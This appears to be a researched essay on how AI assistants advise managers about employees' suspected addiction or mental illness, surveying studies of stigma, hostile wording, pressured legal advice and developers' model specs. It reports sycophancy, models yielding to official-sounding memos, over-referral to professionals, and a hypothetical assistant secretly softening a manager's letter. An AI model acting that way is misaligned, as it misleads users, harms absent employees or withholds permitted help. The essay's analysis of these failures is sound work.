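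### Testing for impairment without guessing at a diagnosis

The case for detection is strongest where a mistake could kill someone. A writer in HIT Consultant gives the example of a pilot whose voice shows strain that no colleague can hear, and asks why an airline should wait for something to go wrong. People are also poor judges of their own state. In tests of a contactless breath sensor for cars, volunteers over the legal alcohol limit often said they would feel comfortable driving, according to *Development of the DADSS Breath Alcohol Sensor System for Automobiles*. The sensor measured their alcohol level accurately within seconds.

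There is also a good argument for early help. Karlin and colleagues note that about half of people with depression in rich countries go undetected. If a flag leads only to a confidential offer of support, the tool in the first illustration would reach 64 people who need support and 92 who don't. Many employers might reasonably accept that. False flags matter more if flagged people are stopped from working. If 2% of an airline's pilots were depressed and the airline grounded everyone the tool flagged, about six in seven of the grounded pilots would not be depressed.

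An employer can often protect safety without knowing what illness someone has. The *Workplace Drug Testing Quick Guide for Supervisors, Safety Professionals and HR*, from the American safety charity the National Safety Council, distinguishes between a drug in the body, impairment at work, and a substance use disorder, which employers tend to confuse. A urine test can stay positive for days or weeks after use, so a positive result doesn't show that someone is impaired now or addicted. Performance tests measure impairment more directly. *Behavioral and Self-Report Cognitive Impairment Differences* describes DRUID, a tablet app that tests reactions, tracking of moving objects, sense of time, and balance, and compares the results with the person's own baseline.

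Gaize, a company in Montana, sells employers a virtual reality headset that automates the eye tests American police use to look for drug and alcohol impairment. Occupational Health & Safety's *Eye-Tracking Tech Offers Alternative Approach to Impairment Screening* (2025) covered the headset when it was shown at a trade congress. *Eye reactions under the influence of drugs of abuse* gives the idea some independent support. In that study, a smartphone app could tell each of four drugs from sobriety, but the subjects were healthy volunteers in controlled light, so the result doesn't show that the headset works on a tired employee early in the morning.

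The National Safety Council's *Technology Spotlight Impairment Detection* says that impairment detection products typically do not identify the cause of impairment, and that their validation is often unclear. In its 2024 survey of 500 employers in safety-sensitive industries, 19% already used them. Although a doctor would need to know the cause, leaving it out can protect an employee. A supervisor who learns that a forklift driver's reactions are too slow today can take him off the forklift without knowing whether he is drunk, ill or exhausted, and an occupational doctor can look into the reason.

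If the man who arrives late on Mondays drove a forklift and seemed unsteady, a breath test could show whether he had alcohol in his body that morning. A positive result would be a good reason to keep him off the forklift, but it would not show that he was an alcoholic or explain why he was late on other Mondays. If he works at a desk and does his job well once he arrives, the problem is punctuality, and the manager can discuss that with him without a detection tool.

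## How accurate and how fair is the advice?

No one seems to have published a test of what AI models tell managers about an employee's addiction, mental illness or request for an accommodation. Researchers could run one fairly easily by sending the message about the late Mondays to many models, changing one detail at a time, and asking employment lawyers and occupational doctors to mark the replies. For now, the best evidence comes from studies in which the person asking is a doctor, a relative, a recruiter or the patient. It suggests that recent models can often apply the relevant rules, but that a slanted or official-sounding request can still lead them to give bad advice. The manager's message is slanted because it presents a guess about alcoholism as a fact.

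### Attitudes towards people who drink

Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, gave five models short descriptions of invented people who met the criteria for alcohol dependence, schizophrenia or major depression, or who had only ordinary troubles. They asked questions from a national American survey of stigma, such as whether the model would be willing to work closely with the person or live next door, and counted answers such as "not willing" as stigmatising. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers about alcohol dependence 43% of the time, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model did so 79% of the time. Four of the five models gave answers that were unwilling when asked about working closely with the person who was dependent on alcohol. None gave stigmatising answers about the people with ordinary troubles.

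It is hard to know how much of this would show up in advice to a manager. A language model has no colleagues, so it is odd to ask whether it would be willing to work with someone, and Moore et al. warn that survey answers are not the same as behaviour. A model that picks "not willing" from a list might still advise the manager to ask the man why he was late. All five models are also old by now.

Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, repeated the exercise on eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.1. They had each model write out its reasoning before choosing an answer, and found substantially more stigma in the reasoning than in the answers. In one case, a model's reasoning supported accepting a woman with depression into the family because her condition was treatable, which implies that someone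 with a chronic illness would be less welcome. The clinicians on the project called this pattern "conditional acceptance". In a workplace, the same reasoning could lead an assistant to suggest keeping the man on only if he enters treatment, which resembles the ordered counselling that led to Emily Kroll's lawsuit.

The researchers work for BetterHelp, which sells therapy with human therapists and may benefit from doubts about AI. Their count also includes statements that would score only 2 on a five-point severity scale, a level they label "low stigma". None of the examples their clinicians confirmed presented mental illness as a moral failing or as hopeless.

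The words in a reply can also do harm. Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, reports in *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language* that researchers asked 14 models 60 questions about alcohol and drug problems. Physicians found stigmatising language in 35.4% of the answers, and in 6.3% when the prompt steered the models away from it. Longer answers were more likely to contain it. The physicians followed official American guidelines, and the hospital group's list of terms to avoid includes "alcoholism", so many readers would consider some of the language they counted ordinary.

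The manager's own wording probably makes this worse. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, a review of AI tools for people with substance use disorders, reports that models used labels such as "addict" and "alcoholic" particularly often when the user had used them first. The manager in the running example wrote "alcoholic". If he asks the assistant to draft a warning letter and the draft includes that word, the company could send the employee written evidence that it regarded him as disabled.

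A RAND study, *Assessing Generative AI Chatbots for Alcohol Misuse Support*, had a more favourable result. Every chatbot avoided stigmatising or judgmental language. They scored highest on empathy, at 4.6 out of 5, and lowest on the quality of their information, at 2.7. All of them gave at least one piece of guidance that the assessors considered inappropriate, overstated or inaccurate. But these chatbots were supporting people with alcohol misuse. Their answers might be less kind when a manager asks about an employee's drinking, though nobody seems to have compared the two situations.

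*Artificial intelligence tools answer addiction questions accurately but lack medical nuance* (Petrova, 2026) describes another evaluation, in which chatbots' answers about addiction broadly matched national guidelines but often lacked the detail needed for an individual decision. The missing detail matters more for a manager than for a curious reader. Correct general information about alcohol use disorder would not help him decide what to do about an employee's four late Mondays, and it could make his theory about them seem better supported than it is.

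Some evidence on bias is more favourable to the employee. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models agreed with general claims about six workplace topics, in 12 languages. One claim was that a candidate with an employment gap performs as well in the job as one without. All ten models leaned towards the candidate with the gap, with scores from 0.34 (DeepSeek V3.2) to 1.78 (GPT-5.2) on a scale from −2 to +2. People sometimes have employment gaps because they left work for treatment, but none of the six topics concerned health or addiction.

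Guey and colleagues found no published study of whether people with employment gaps perform as well as others once hired, so a sympathetic answer may not be accurate. It is also easy to agree with a fair-minded general statement. Moore's models responded to a description of a particular person who drank, which is closer to what a manager would write.

### When the assistant hears only one side

The advice probably changes when a manager describes the same facts in hostile rather than neutral words. The best evidence comes from medicine. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral notes about invented patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. They also wrote hostile versions with identical test results and vital signs. For example, a patient who "still has" severe pain in the neutral note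 "is insisting" that he has it in the hostile one. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the notes and chose what to do.

The hostile wording pushed the models towards doing less for the patient. One sentence was enough to change decisions, and adding more changed them further. Wording that cast doubt on the patient's account had the largest effect on treatment. Wording mattered far more than the patient's race, gender or age, so a model could pass an ordinary test for demographic bias and still be swayed by hostile wording.

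The effect was strongest for fibromyalgia, where one of the options was to complete forms for a workplace accommodation. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because fibromyalgia has no objective marker, so a model has less evidence to weigh against the doubt. An assistant also lacks objective evidence for much of what a manager writes. For example, "he claims his train was late" and "he told me his train was late" report the same event, and the assistant has no train records to check. However, the study did not cover addiction or psychiatric illness, and its models were making a doctor's decisions.

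The researchers also tried two remedies on the most biased model for each illness. Giving the model more room to reason reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well, apparently because it often failed to identify the loaded words. Asking the assistant to "be objective" may therefore help a manager less than expected.

A related problem is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. Cheng and colleagues published the main study of it in *Science* in 2026. The 11 models they tested endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than people did when responding to the same accounts of personal conflicts and questionable behaviour. In further experiments, participants discussed a conflict, sometimes one from their own lives. Those who had an agreeable AI became more convinced that they were right and less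 willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the agreeable answers as better, so users can't be relied on to notice the problem.

The same tendency appears with factual errors. In another study described by Mass General Brigham, general-purpose models tended to comply with illogical medical requests rather than question them, though further training improved their responses.

The manager's message about late Mondays is a harder case than most of these. When someone describes a quarrel with a friend, the story often contains signs that the storyteller behaved badly. The manager's message contains nothing that contradicts him, because it leaves out facts that might, such as how often everyone else is late. An assistant could avoid flattery and still go wrong by accepting his premise, for instance by explaining how to dismiss "an employee with alcoholism". To do better, it has to ask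 about what he left out.

The message "He must be an alcoholic, can I fire him?" is so blunt that a recent model would probably warn the manager about disability law. A request to "help me write a performance plan for someone who has been unreliable since his divorce" has no such obvious warning sign, so the manager may get a well-written plan and no questions. But the manager is entitled to deal with repeated lateness, and people would soon stop using an assistant that treated every complaint about an employee as prejudice.

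### How the answer changes with who asks

Models give different advice about the same illness depending on who is asking. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, wrote 19 short cases, one of them about alcohol use disorder. Each case had three versions, written as a clinician describing a patient, a relative describing a loved one, and a patient describing themselves. They sent these to 41 models and collected 35,055 answers. The models advised consulting a professional in 95% of their answers to relatives and patients but only 66% of their answers to clinicians. They also gave clinicians more information about specific treatments. When asked an open question about binge eating, the models recommended the one drug approved for it in the United States in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% of answers to relatives and 18% of answers to patients.

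The clinician's version named the diagnosis for all 17 conditions, while the relative's and the patient's versions usually described only symptoms. The answers may therefore differ partly because the diagnosis was named, rather than because of the person's role.

None of the three versions involved a manager. Like the clinician, a manager writes about someone else in a professional tone, and the manager in the running example also supplies a diagnosis. He might therefore get fewer warnings too, though he has no medical training and nobody has examined the employee. The usual warning, "Consult a mental health professional", is good advice for a patient but would not help the manager much, because he needs advice to speak to HR, a lawyer or an occupational doctor.

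Flathers and colleagues also included two cases in which nobody needed treatment, and the models mostly handled them sensibly. They recommended an average of 1.6 interventions for a person under temporary stress, compared with 11.8 across all the cases. When they rated a list of options for that person, they rated doing nothing highest or joint highest 93% of the time. Models can evidently leave a healthy person alone when the description makes it fairly clear that he is healthy. The manager's message doesn't make that clear, because it mentions only the man's lateness and a smell.

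Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Please Reach Out*, examined when models refer people to professionals. They wrote 840 short first-person statements covering 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety at four levels of severity, and gave them to eight models, most of them small. The models made referrals much more often when a statement described a mild symptom than when it described none. As severity increased further, some models made more referrals, but others barely changed. All eight referred the user to a professional even after the harmless remark "My energy levels have not changed much."

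In a sample of the answers that a team member checked by hand, the models suggested a diagnosis 23.5% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 7.1% of answers and Google's Gemma 3 12B in 45.2%. Under mental health first aid guidelines, which are written for untrained helpers, a helper should not diagnose the person in distress. This is even more important when the user is a manager, because he may act on a wrong diagnosis of an employee, whereas someone asking about himself can reject it. The manager's belief about the employee's health can then create legal problems for the employer.

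Benson and colleagues found that telling a model before the conversation to play a fantasy character cut referrals by more than half in most of the models. An AI coach also has an assigned character, but the effect may be much smaller or absent, because a supportive coach is very different from a character such as the cruel demon-hunter used in the experiment. Still, a test of the underlying model may not predict how the finished product behaves. Flathers and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, because they sent questions directly to the models, without the added instructions, memory and web search of a consumer chatbot.

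### Employment law

The best-known failure dates from April 2024, when New York City's official chatbot for small businesses, which ran on Microsoft's AI service, gave false answers about employment law. According to SHRM, it suggested that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, not disclosing a pregnancy or refusing to cut their dreadlocks. The chatbot carried a warning that it might be wrong and that its answers were not legal advice. The city left it online while Microsoft worked with officials to improve it. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the episode is weak evidence about current ones.

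*HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, November 2026) is a much better test. It gave 18 models a bank of 200 questions and told each model to choose 25 for a job interview. Fifty of the questions were unlawful under US federal law, including whether the applicant had ever been treated for drug addiction or mental health problems, and whether they had been through an alcohol rehabilitation programme. A model choosing at random would pick unlawful questions 25% of the time. Given only the job details, no model exceeded 6.6%, and several of the newer ones were at or near zero.

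The researchers then added a memo to the request. In one, a hiring manager wanted to know about applicants' health and home life. In the others, a senior executive overrode the hiring guidelines, a company policy made such topics mandatory, or an insurer demanded staff with no pre-existing conditions. All four memos led to more unlawful questions, and the policy and insurance memos had the largest effects. With the policy memo, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of unlawful questions rose from 0% to 63.4%, or about 16 questions out of 25. Its extended reasoning was off in the main test, so it might do better in normal use. OpenAI's newer models chose far fewer unlawful questions than its older ones. With the insurance memo, GPT-4o-mini chose them 41.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 0.6%.

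Instructing the models to obey the law and naming the relevant statutes removed most of the problem. This cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's average across the four memos from 36.9% to 1.2%. Adding long extracts from the law made little further difference. Nghiem and colleagues think this suggests that the models already had the legal knowledge and needed a prompt to apply it.

These results are more worrying for company HR agents than for general chatbots, because an employer can write its policies into an HR agent's standing instructions, and the official policy had a larger effect than the individual manager's memo. A careless line in those instructions, such as "managers must establish the medical cause of repeated absence", could distort the advice to every manager in the company.

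The law on applicants is simpler than the law on current employees, so good results on this test may not carry over. An American employer may not ask about disabilities before making a job offer. With a current employee, the assistant would have to judge whether four late Mondays and a reported smell are enough evidence to justify such a question. An assistant could also be too cautious. One of the unlawful questions the models chose most often was whether the applicant needed a reasonable accommodation. A manager may ask a current employee whether anything would help him arrive on time. An assistant that applied the rule for applicants would discourage that question, which is one of the most useful things the manager could say.

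Other legal tests are less relevant to a manager's question. One task in *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) has models read a court's findings and identify the employee, the company that signed the contract and the company where the employee actually worked. A model could do this perfectly and still give poor advice about an employee who drinks.

### Is addiction a disability? It depends on the country

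Asking an assistant whether addiction counts as a disability is a useful test, because the correct answer depends on the country. In the United States, alcohol use disorder can be a protected disability even while the person is still drinking.

In Britain, under regulations made in 2010 under the Equality Act, addiction to alcohol, nicotine or any other substance does not count as an impairment unless it began with prescribed drugs or other medical treatment. But if heavy drinking has led to depression or liver disease, that illness can be a disability whatever caused it. An employee with enough service can also claim unfair dismissal, so a British company needs a fair reason and a fair procedure to dismiss someone even when no disability is involved. An assistant that replies only that "addiction is not a disability in Britain" is correct, but a manager who relies on that answer could still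 end up facing a tribunal claim.

Canadian law treats addiction as a disability, and employers must accommodate it up to the point of undue hardship. But they can sometimes dismiss an addicted employee, as the Supreme Court of Canada showed in *Stewart v. Elk Valley Coal* (2017). Ian Stewart drove a loader at an Alberta mine where company policy told employees to disclose any addiction before an accident and promised treatment to those who did. Employees who hadn't disclosed an addiction, had an accident and then tested positive for drugs could expect to lose their jobs. Stewart used cocaine on his days off and told nobody. He tested positive after a minor accident and then said he thought he was addicted, and the company fired him.

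A human rights tribunal found that the company had dismissed Stewart for breaking the policy and not because of his addiction, and the Supreme Court held that this conclusion was reasonable. One judge dissented. The tribunal had accepted that Stewart was in denial about his addiction but found that he could still follow the policy. A Canadian manager might think that addiction gives no protection if an assistant reported only the result, or that he could never dismiss anyone with an addiction if it reported only the general rule.

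No published test seems to have asked models this question for all three countries, and HireWatch covers only American federal law. Some indirect evidence suggests that models lean towards American answers. In *Curbside Chatbots*, models cited the American drug regulator in 19.9% of answers and other countries' regulators in fewer than 0.1%. However, the researchers wrote in American English from American accounts and named no country, so the models may have correctly inferred where the user was. A manager in Leeds should tell the assistant that he is in Britain, and the assistant should ask where he is if he doesn't.

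### Compared with a manager who has no help

The manager will probably do something about the Mondays even without an assistant, so the advice should be compared with what he would do alone. People have many of the same faults as the models. Moore and colleagues took their questions from a survey designed to measure stigma among the American public. Huang and colleagues tested models for a weakness that earlier research had found in human doctors, who treat patients less thoroughly after reading hostile notes.

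For HireWatch, Nghiem and colleagues also had HR professionals with hiring or interviewing experience choose questions from the same bank as the models. Without pressure, 1.2% of the professionals' choices were unlawful. This rose to 11.6% under the policy memo, and an instruction that named the law brought it down to 1.9%. Nine of the 18 models did worse than the professionals under the policy memo. An ordinary manager would presumably do worse than an HR professional, but the study did not include any ordinary managers.

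*Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people and models write difficult emails. It used a game in which the player acts as an HR officer and has to solve awkward problems in writing, such as refusing a valued new employee a private office. People passed 23.5% of the time. The two best models passed 48% and 54% of the time, while several weaker ones did about as well as people. When models rewrote emails that people had drafted, the new versions were often better than emails written by either people or models alone.

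The emails were judged by another model, GPT-4o, which may be biased toward text written by models. Length explained only part of the models' advantage. None of the five scenarios concerned health. Even so, many of the human emails were curt or dismissive, and a model could plausibly improve the tone of an irritated manager's message.

The models' emails were also more empathetic than most of the human ones. This is not always an advantage, because a kind sentence such as "I know you have been struggling with alcohol, and I want to support you" would put the manager's guess about the employee's drinking in writing.

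Training managers is the older way to improve these conversations, and at least one good trial has tested it. Milligan-Saville and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 128 managers in the fire and rescue service of New South Wales, Australia, to either a waiting list or a four-hour course on common mental illnesses and how to talk to employees who might be unwell. The researchers compared sick leave among nearly 2,000 of the managers' staff over the next six months.

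Work-related sick leave fell from 1.56% to 1.28% of working time under the trained managers and rose from 0.95% to 1.23% under the others. The researchers estimated that the training saved almost £10 for every pound it cost. But the difference in work-related sick leave only just reached statistical significance, and ordinary sick leave, which was much more common, showed no significant difference. The two groups started far apart and ended almost level, so some of the change may have been a drift back towards the average. Still, the trial gives some reason to think that a few hours of instruction can change how managers treat people who are ill, and that their staff may benefit. Nobody seems to have run a similar trial of an AI assistant.

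Assistants could help because few managers will have taken such a course, and those who have may not remember it when they need it. An assistant is available at that moment. A good one would advise the manager to set aside his theory, check the attendance records, talk to the employee, and consult HR. A recent model could probably do this if instructed to. If the manager would otherwise have confronted the employee about his drinking, or quietly fired him, that advice would protect both of them.

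The case for using an assistant is weaker where it replaces a person, as it did at IBM. An experienced HR partner might have known the employee, remembered how the company handled the last such case, and heard the anger in the manager's voice. For a manager in a 20-person firm with no HR department, the alternative is often a web search or a guess, so even a flawed assistant could be a clear improvement.

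## Whose interests does the assistant serve?

The employer usually pays for a manager-facing assistant and the manager types the questions, but the employee has the most to lose from the answers. The employee's and employer's interests overlap a good deal. Neither benefits if a forklift driver works drunk. If an employee with a drinking problem recovers, he keeps his job and the company keeps someone who knows the work. Both are also better off if the company obeys the law, because a lawsuit costs the employer money and can take up years of the employee's life.

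The employer's and employee's interests differ over money, time and information. Even unpaid medical leave costs the employer money, because the employer has to cover the work and keep up the employee's health insurance. The manager wants an answer today, while the employee may need two weeks to see a doctor. An employer that expects to dismiss someone wants written evidence that will stand up in court, and the employee wants to see that evidence and answer it. Their shared interest in avoiding a lawsuit is only partial, because the employer can avoid one either by treating the employee fairly or by concealing the reason for the dismissal.

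The manager's interests can also differ from the company's. A manager who is tired of covering for an employee may want to fire him by Friday, but the company would have to defend the dismissal. An assistant that pleases the manager may therefore harm the company as well as the employee.

### "Help me document this"

Suppose the manager types "help me document this" after the employee's fourth late Monday. An honest record would include the dates, times and rule that belong in any warning about lateness, as well as the reason the employee gave and any help the manager offered. This record would protect the employer if the employee sued. It would also protect the employee, because it would preserve his explanation and show that he had been late four times, even if people later remembered him as "constantly late".

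The same words could come from a manager who has already decided to dismiss the man and now needs reasons. The manager might spend one afternoon listing every small fault since January. Every entry could be true, but the list might include nothing in the man's favour, and there might be no similar list for anyone else. An assistant makes such a file quicker to write and more convincing by turning irritated fragments into calm, professional prose. This also hides the irritation, which someone in HR might have noticed in the manager's own draft.

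The assistant often can't tell which of these managers is typing, but it can write a record that is harder to misuse. It can date the note on the day the manager writes it, separate what the manager saw from what a colleague reported, and leave room for the employee's account. This takes an honest manager a few extra minutes, while a manager who wanted the notes to look several months old would have to ask for false dates, which the assistant could refuse to provide.

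A request about a planned treatment leave is harder. An employee tells her manager that she will start a month of residential treatment for alcohol dependence in three weeks, and HR approves the leave. The manager writes to the assistant: "I need her out before the leave starts. Her work has been slipping since spring. Help me document it."

If the FMLA, the federal law on medical leave, covers her, the company may not dismiss her to avoid giving her leave, even though the leave hasn't begun. It may still dismiss her for an unrelated reason, but it must be able to show that it would have done so anyway. Much depends on whether her work has slipped and whether anyone considered dismissing her for it before she asked for leave. The manager's first sentence suggests that the leave is the real reason.

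### The assistant as the employer's agent

One view is that the assistant works for the employer and owes the employee only what the law requires. The best argument for this view is that it makes clear whom the assistant serves. Company lawyers work this way. Under American professional rules, their client is the company, not the manager who calls them, and they must explain this to the manager when his or her interests conflict with the company's. Legislatures have also already weighed employers' interests against those of sick and disabled workers, and a software company has no obvious authority to strike a different balance for thousands of employers.

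This approach handles the late Mondays fairly well in the United States, because the steps that protect the company from a lawsuit also give the man a fair hearing. It also works for the treatment leave if the FMLA applies, because an assistant loyal to the company would warn that dismissing the woman now risks a lawsuit, even though the manager wants to hear something else.

The employee loses this protection wherever the law has a gap. If the woman works for a private company with 12 employees, neither the FMLA nor the ADA covers her. Unless a state law protected her, the assistant would help the manager dismiss her. Even at a larger company, employees usually have to file a complaint to enforce these laws, and she may never learn about her manager's conversation with the assistant.

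An assistant focused only on the employer's legal risk might also reword the reasons for dismissal until a court would accept them, without checking whether they are true. Lawyers face a similar temptation, but they can lose their licence if they knowingly offer false evidence.

### A duty to the absent employee

Another view is that the assistant owes fairness and privacy to an absent third party, no matter who pays for the assistant. The man who is late on Mondays could lose his income over a conversation he doesn't know about. Society already expects some professionals to be fair to people who don't pay them. A company pays its auditor, for example, but investors rely on the auditor's honesty. Fairness often helps the employer too, since acting on a wrong guess can be expensive. Scale is another reason for fairness, because a model that treats managers' guesses as facts could affect thousands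 of companies, while a careless HR adviser affects only one.

The main objection is that fairness requires hearing both sides, and the assistant has only the manager's. It might overcorrect, for instance by softening a warning letter it considers harsh and not telling the manager. That would deceive the manager, who might then switch to a tool with weaker ethical safeguards. The colleagues who have covered for the man on four Mondays are also third parties, and an assistant that protected only him would be unfair to them.

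These are good objections to an assistant that acts as the employee's advocate, but they are much weaker against a limited duty. The assistant could avoid presenting guesses as facts or spreading private information that the task doesn't need, refuse to help deceive the employee, and encourage the manager to hear from him before deciding. The assistant would still help the manager write a warning about lateness, but without mentioning alcohol.

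The assistant would openly decline to help the manager build a case for dismissing the woman before her treatment leave starts, whatever the size of the company. It could offer to help him raise any real problems with her work. If he has also discovered this week that she falsified invoices, her leave doesn't excuse that. The assistant could help plan an investigation in which she gets to answer the allegation, and suggest that somebody else decide the outcome, because this manager has already said he wants her out.

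### Refusing individual health cases

On a stricter view, the assistant should refuse to discuss any individual employee's health and should refer the manager to a trained person. The assistant can't examine the employee, it has only the manager's account, and the conversation creates another record of sensitive information. A rule with no exceptions is also easier to test than an instruction to be fair.

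*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, offers some support for a flat rule. It generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but says that rules make most sense where mistakes are very serious, where judgement may be unreliable, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. A manager's question about firing a suspected alcoholic arguably meets all three conditions.

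But the rule would be easy to get around. The manager in the treatment-leave example could delete the word "leave" and ask for help with a poor performer. The assistant would then give advice without knowing about the leave, which should have made it refuse. A refusal would also fail a manager who wants to know what to say tomorrow to an employee who has just told her he is depressed. If she works in a small firm with no HR department, she may have nobody else to ask. Askell and colleagues themselves warn that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

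A partial refusal could work well in the case of the late Mondays. If the assistant said that it wouldn't judge whether the man was an alcoholic but would help with his lateness, the manager would probably ask about the lateness, which is the better question. So a narrower rule seems more sensible. The assistant should never judge whether a particular employee is ill or addicted, but it should answer questions about conduct, the law and how to talk to the employee. Together with the limited duty of fairness, this rule would let the assistant help with nearly everything a manager legitimately needs. It would still be hard to apply when a manager hides the reason for asking.

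### What AI developers say about conflicting interests

Askell and colleagues distinguish between "principals", on whose behalf Claude acts, and other people whose interests it should take into account. The principals are Anthropic, the "operator" that builds a product on Claude, and the user. If an employer sets up an HR agent on Claude, the employer is the operator, the manager is the user, and the employee the manager asks about is one of the other people.

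In a negotiation, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" but should not represent that party's interests. When the operator and user want different things, Claude should lean towards the operator, with several exceptions, including when doing so would mean "causing significant harm to third parties". This is close to the limited duty of fairness, since Claude works for the employer and the manager but has to respect some limits that protect everyone else.

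It is unclear how far those limits would protect the man. Askell and colleagues leave open whether losing a job counts as "significant harm". They list factors for weighing harm, but these conflict in his case. A dismissal is serious and hard to reverse, and someone with an addiction may be vulnerable. But the manager would carry it out, and Askell and colleagues generally treat harm that Claude causes directly as worse than harm that someone else freely chooses to do with its help. They also tell Claude never to help an operator discriminate illegally against users or violate users' privacy. The man isn't a user, so he has to rely on the vaguer passages about third parties.

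It helps to imagine 1,000 managers sending the same message and to choose the best response to all of them. Most managers who type "help me document this" probably want an ordinary record, so the assistant should help them write an honest one. Far fewer of those who type "I need her out before the leave starts" could have a good reason.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which it last revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to what people intend. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers direct their applications within boundaries that OpenAI sets, and users direct the model within the boundaries set by OpenAI and the developer. One of the five values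 is care, which includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected and respect for professional norms. The people affected could include an employee who isn't part of the conversation.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the order of authority was fundamentally unchanged, but that the description of the highest-level rules now puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information or violating applicable laws". Helping to dismiss the woman because of her treatment leave could break the law. It is less clear whether a model exposes private information when it discusses a suspicion the manager already has.

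The new Spec also tells the model to warn users without overruling them. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI worries about a model "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". Its example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. Under this approach, the model would warn the manager about calling the man an alcoholic and then let the manager decide. But much of the harm from an angry email falls on the user who sends it, while most of the harm from a manager's mistake about the man's drinking would fall on the man.

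The Spec also covers information that belongs in one setting but not in another. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes OpenAI's example of a user who once told the model that she was pregnant. If she later asks for a draft message to her colleagues, the draft must not reveal the pregnancy. The message is about changing restaurants, according to Loupia's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026).

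By the same reasoning, if the manager asked for a note telling the team that the man now starts at ten, the draft should not mention alcohol. But the pregnant user was protecting her own secret, whereas the manager is passing on a guess about somebody else. Her case doesn't settle whether the model should use that guess when it advises the manager in private.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that "people need to understand how and why AI is treating them" and be able to question it. The man can do neither unless someone tells him about the conversation. Both developers also admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

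### Company doctors and EAP counsellors

Occupational physicians and EAP counsellors have long faced a similar conflict, because the employer often pays them to see its employees. The International Commission on Occupational Health's code of ethics, last revised in 2014, tells physicians to serve workers' health and keep their professional independence. After a required examination, physicians may tell management whether the employee is fit for the job and what restrictions are needed, but not the diagnosis. If the employee's condition could endanger others, the physician must tell the employee so. In particularly hazardous situations, the physician must also tell management what measures would protect those people.

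A 1985 international labour convention adds that employers may not require occupational health staff to verify the reasons for an absence. The United States has not ratified the convention, but the rule is relevant because the manager is asking the assistant to do something very similar.

If a British manager referred the man to an occupational physician, the physician would explain to him who had asked for the report and what it would cover, and would hear his account of the Mondays. She would normally offer to show him the report before sending it. She might advise that he is fit to work but should start at ten for the next two months. The manager would then know what to do without learning whether the man drinks. An American employer would need better evidence than it has now to require such an examination.

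EAP counsellors explain the limits of confidentiality at the start. When an employee contacts the programme on his own, the employer normally learns nothing about him and receives only anonymous totals. If a manager formally referred him, the counsellor may confirm that he attended, but only with his written consent. Counsellors can break confidentiality in a few situations, such as serious danger to someone, suspected child abuse or a court order.

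In the United States, the law may also keep conversations with employee assistance programme (EAP) counsellors out of court. In *Oleszko v. State Compensation Insurance Fund* (2001), a federal appeals court extended the legal privilege for psychotherapy to these counsellors, including unlicensed ones. No American court seems to have recognised a similar privilege for talking to a chatbot about one's health.

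Professional ethics have not always protected workers. In 1949 the medical director of Johns-Manville, an American asbestos company, advised against telling workers that their X-rays showed early signs of asbestosis, so that the company could keep benefiting from their experience. Codes of ethics work better when someone enforces them. Today a patient can complain about a doctor to a regulator, which can take away the doctor's licence.

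Almost none of these protections apply to an assistant. It doesn't meet the employee, explain its role to him or ask for his consent. A physician can cite her code of ethics to refuse an employer's improper request, but an employer can rewrite its HR agent's instructions, within the developer's limits. The assistant has no licence to lose, and the employee has no professional body to complain to. The developers' documents resemble codes of ethics in some ways, but each company writes its own and can change it.

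### When an employee confides in the HR chatbot

Employees use company HR chatbots too, sometimes to ask about their own health. *HR Privacy in the Age of AI*, an article by in-house lawyers in ACC Docket, suggests that some employees would rather ask a chatbot than a colleague about an employee assistance programme (EAP) referral or insurance cover for a medical procedure. The lawyers call this benefit "perceived privacy" because the software may keep a record of the conversation.

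In a 2019 study published by Oracle, which sells HR software, 64% of employees seeking advice would trust a "robot" over their manager. The study came out three years before ChatGPT, and a general preference for robots is weak evidence that people would tell one about an addiction. Understanding feelings was the task that workers in the study most often thought managers did better.

In Management-Issues' *A Conversation with Valence's Anand Chopra-McGowan* (2025), the European head of Valence, which sells an AI coach, says that people often feel freer to explore sensitive topics with it, "without fear of judgment or consequence". He offers no data, and says in the same interview that every conversation adds to the coach's memory. Valence promises confidentiality, but an employee who feels safe with its coach may also feel safe with an HR chatbot whose owner has made no such promise.

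Independent research gives the claim some support. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, people talked to an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid to disclose things about themselves and showed more sadness than those who believed a person did. They opened up because they thought no human was involved, and an employee who assumes this about an HR chatbot may be wrong.

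The employer may be able to read the whole conversation, depending on how it has set up the tool. American law gives employees little protection on a company's own systems. In *Smyth v. Pillsbury* (1996), an employee sued after the company fired him over emails that he said it had promised to keep confidential. A federal court dismissed his claim.

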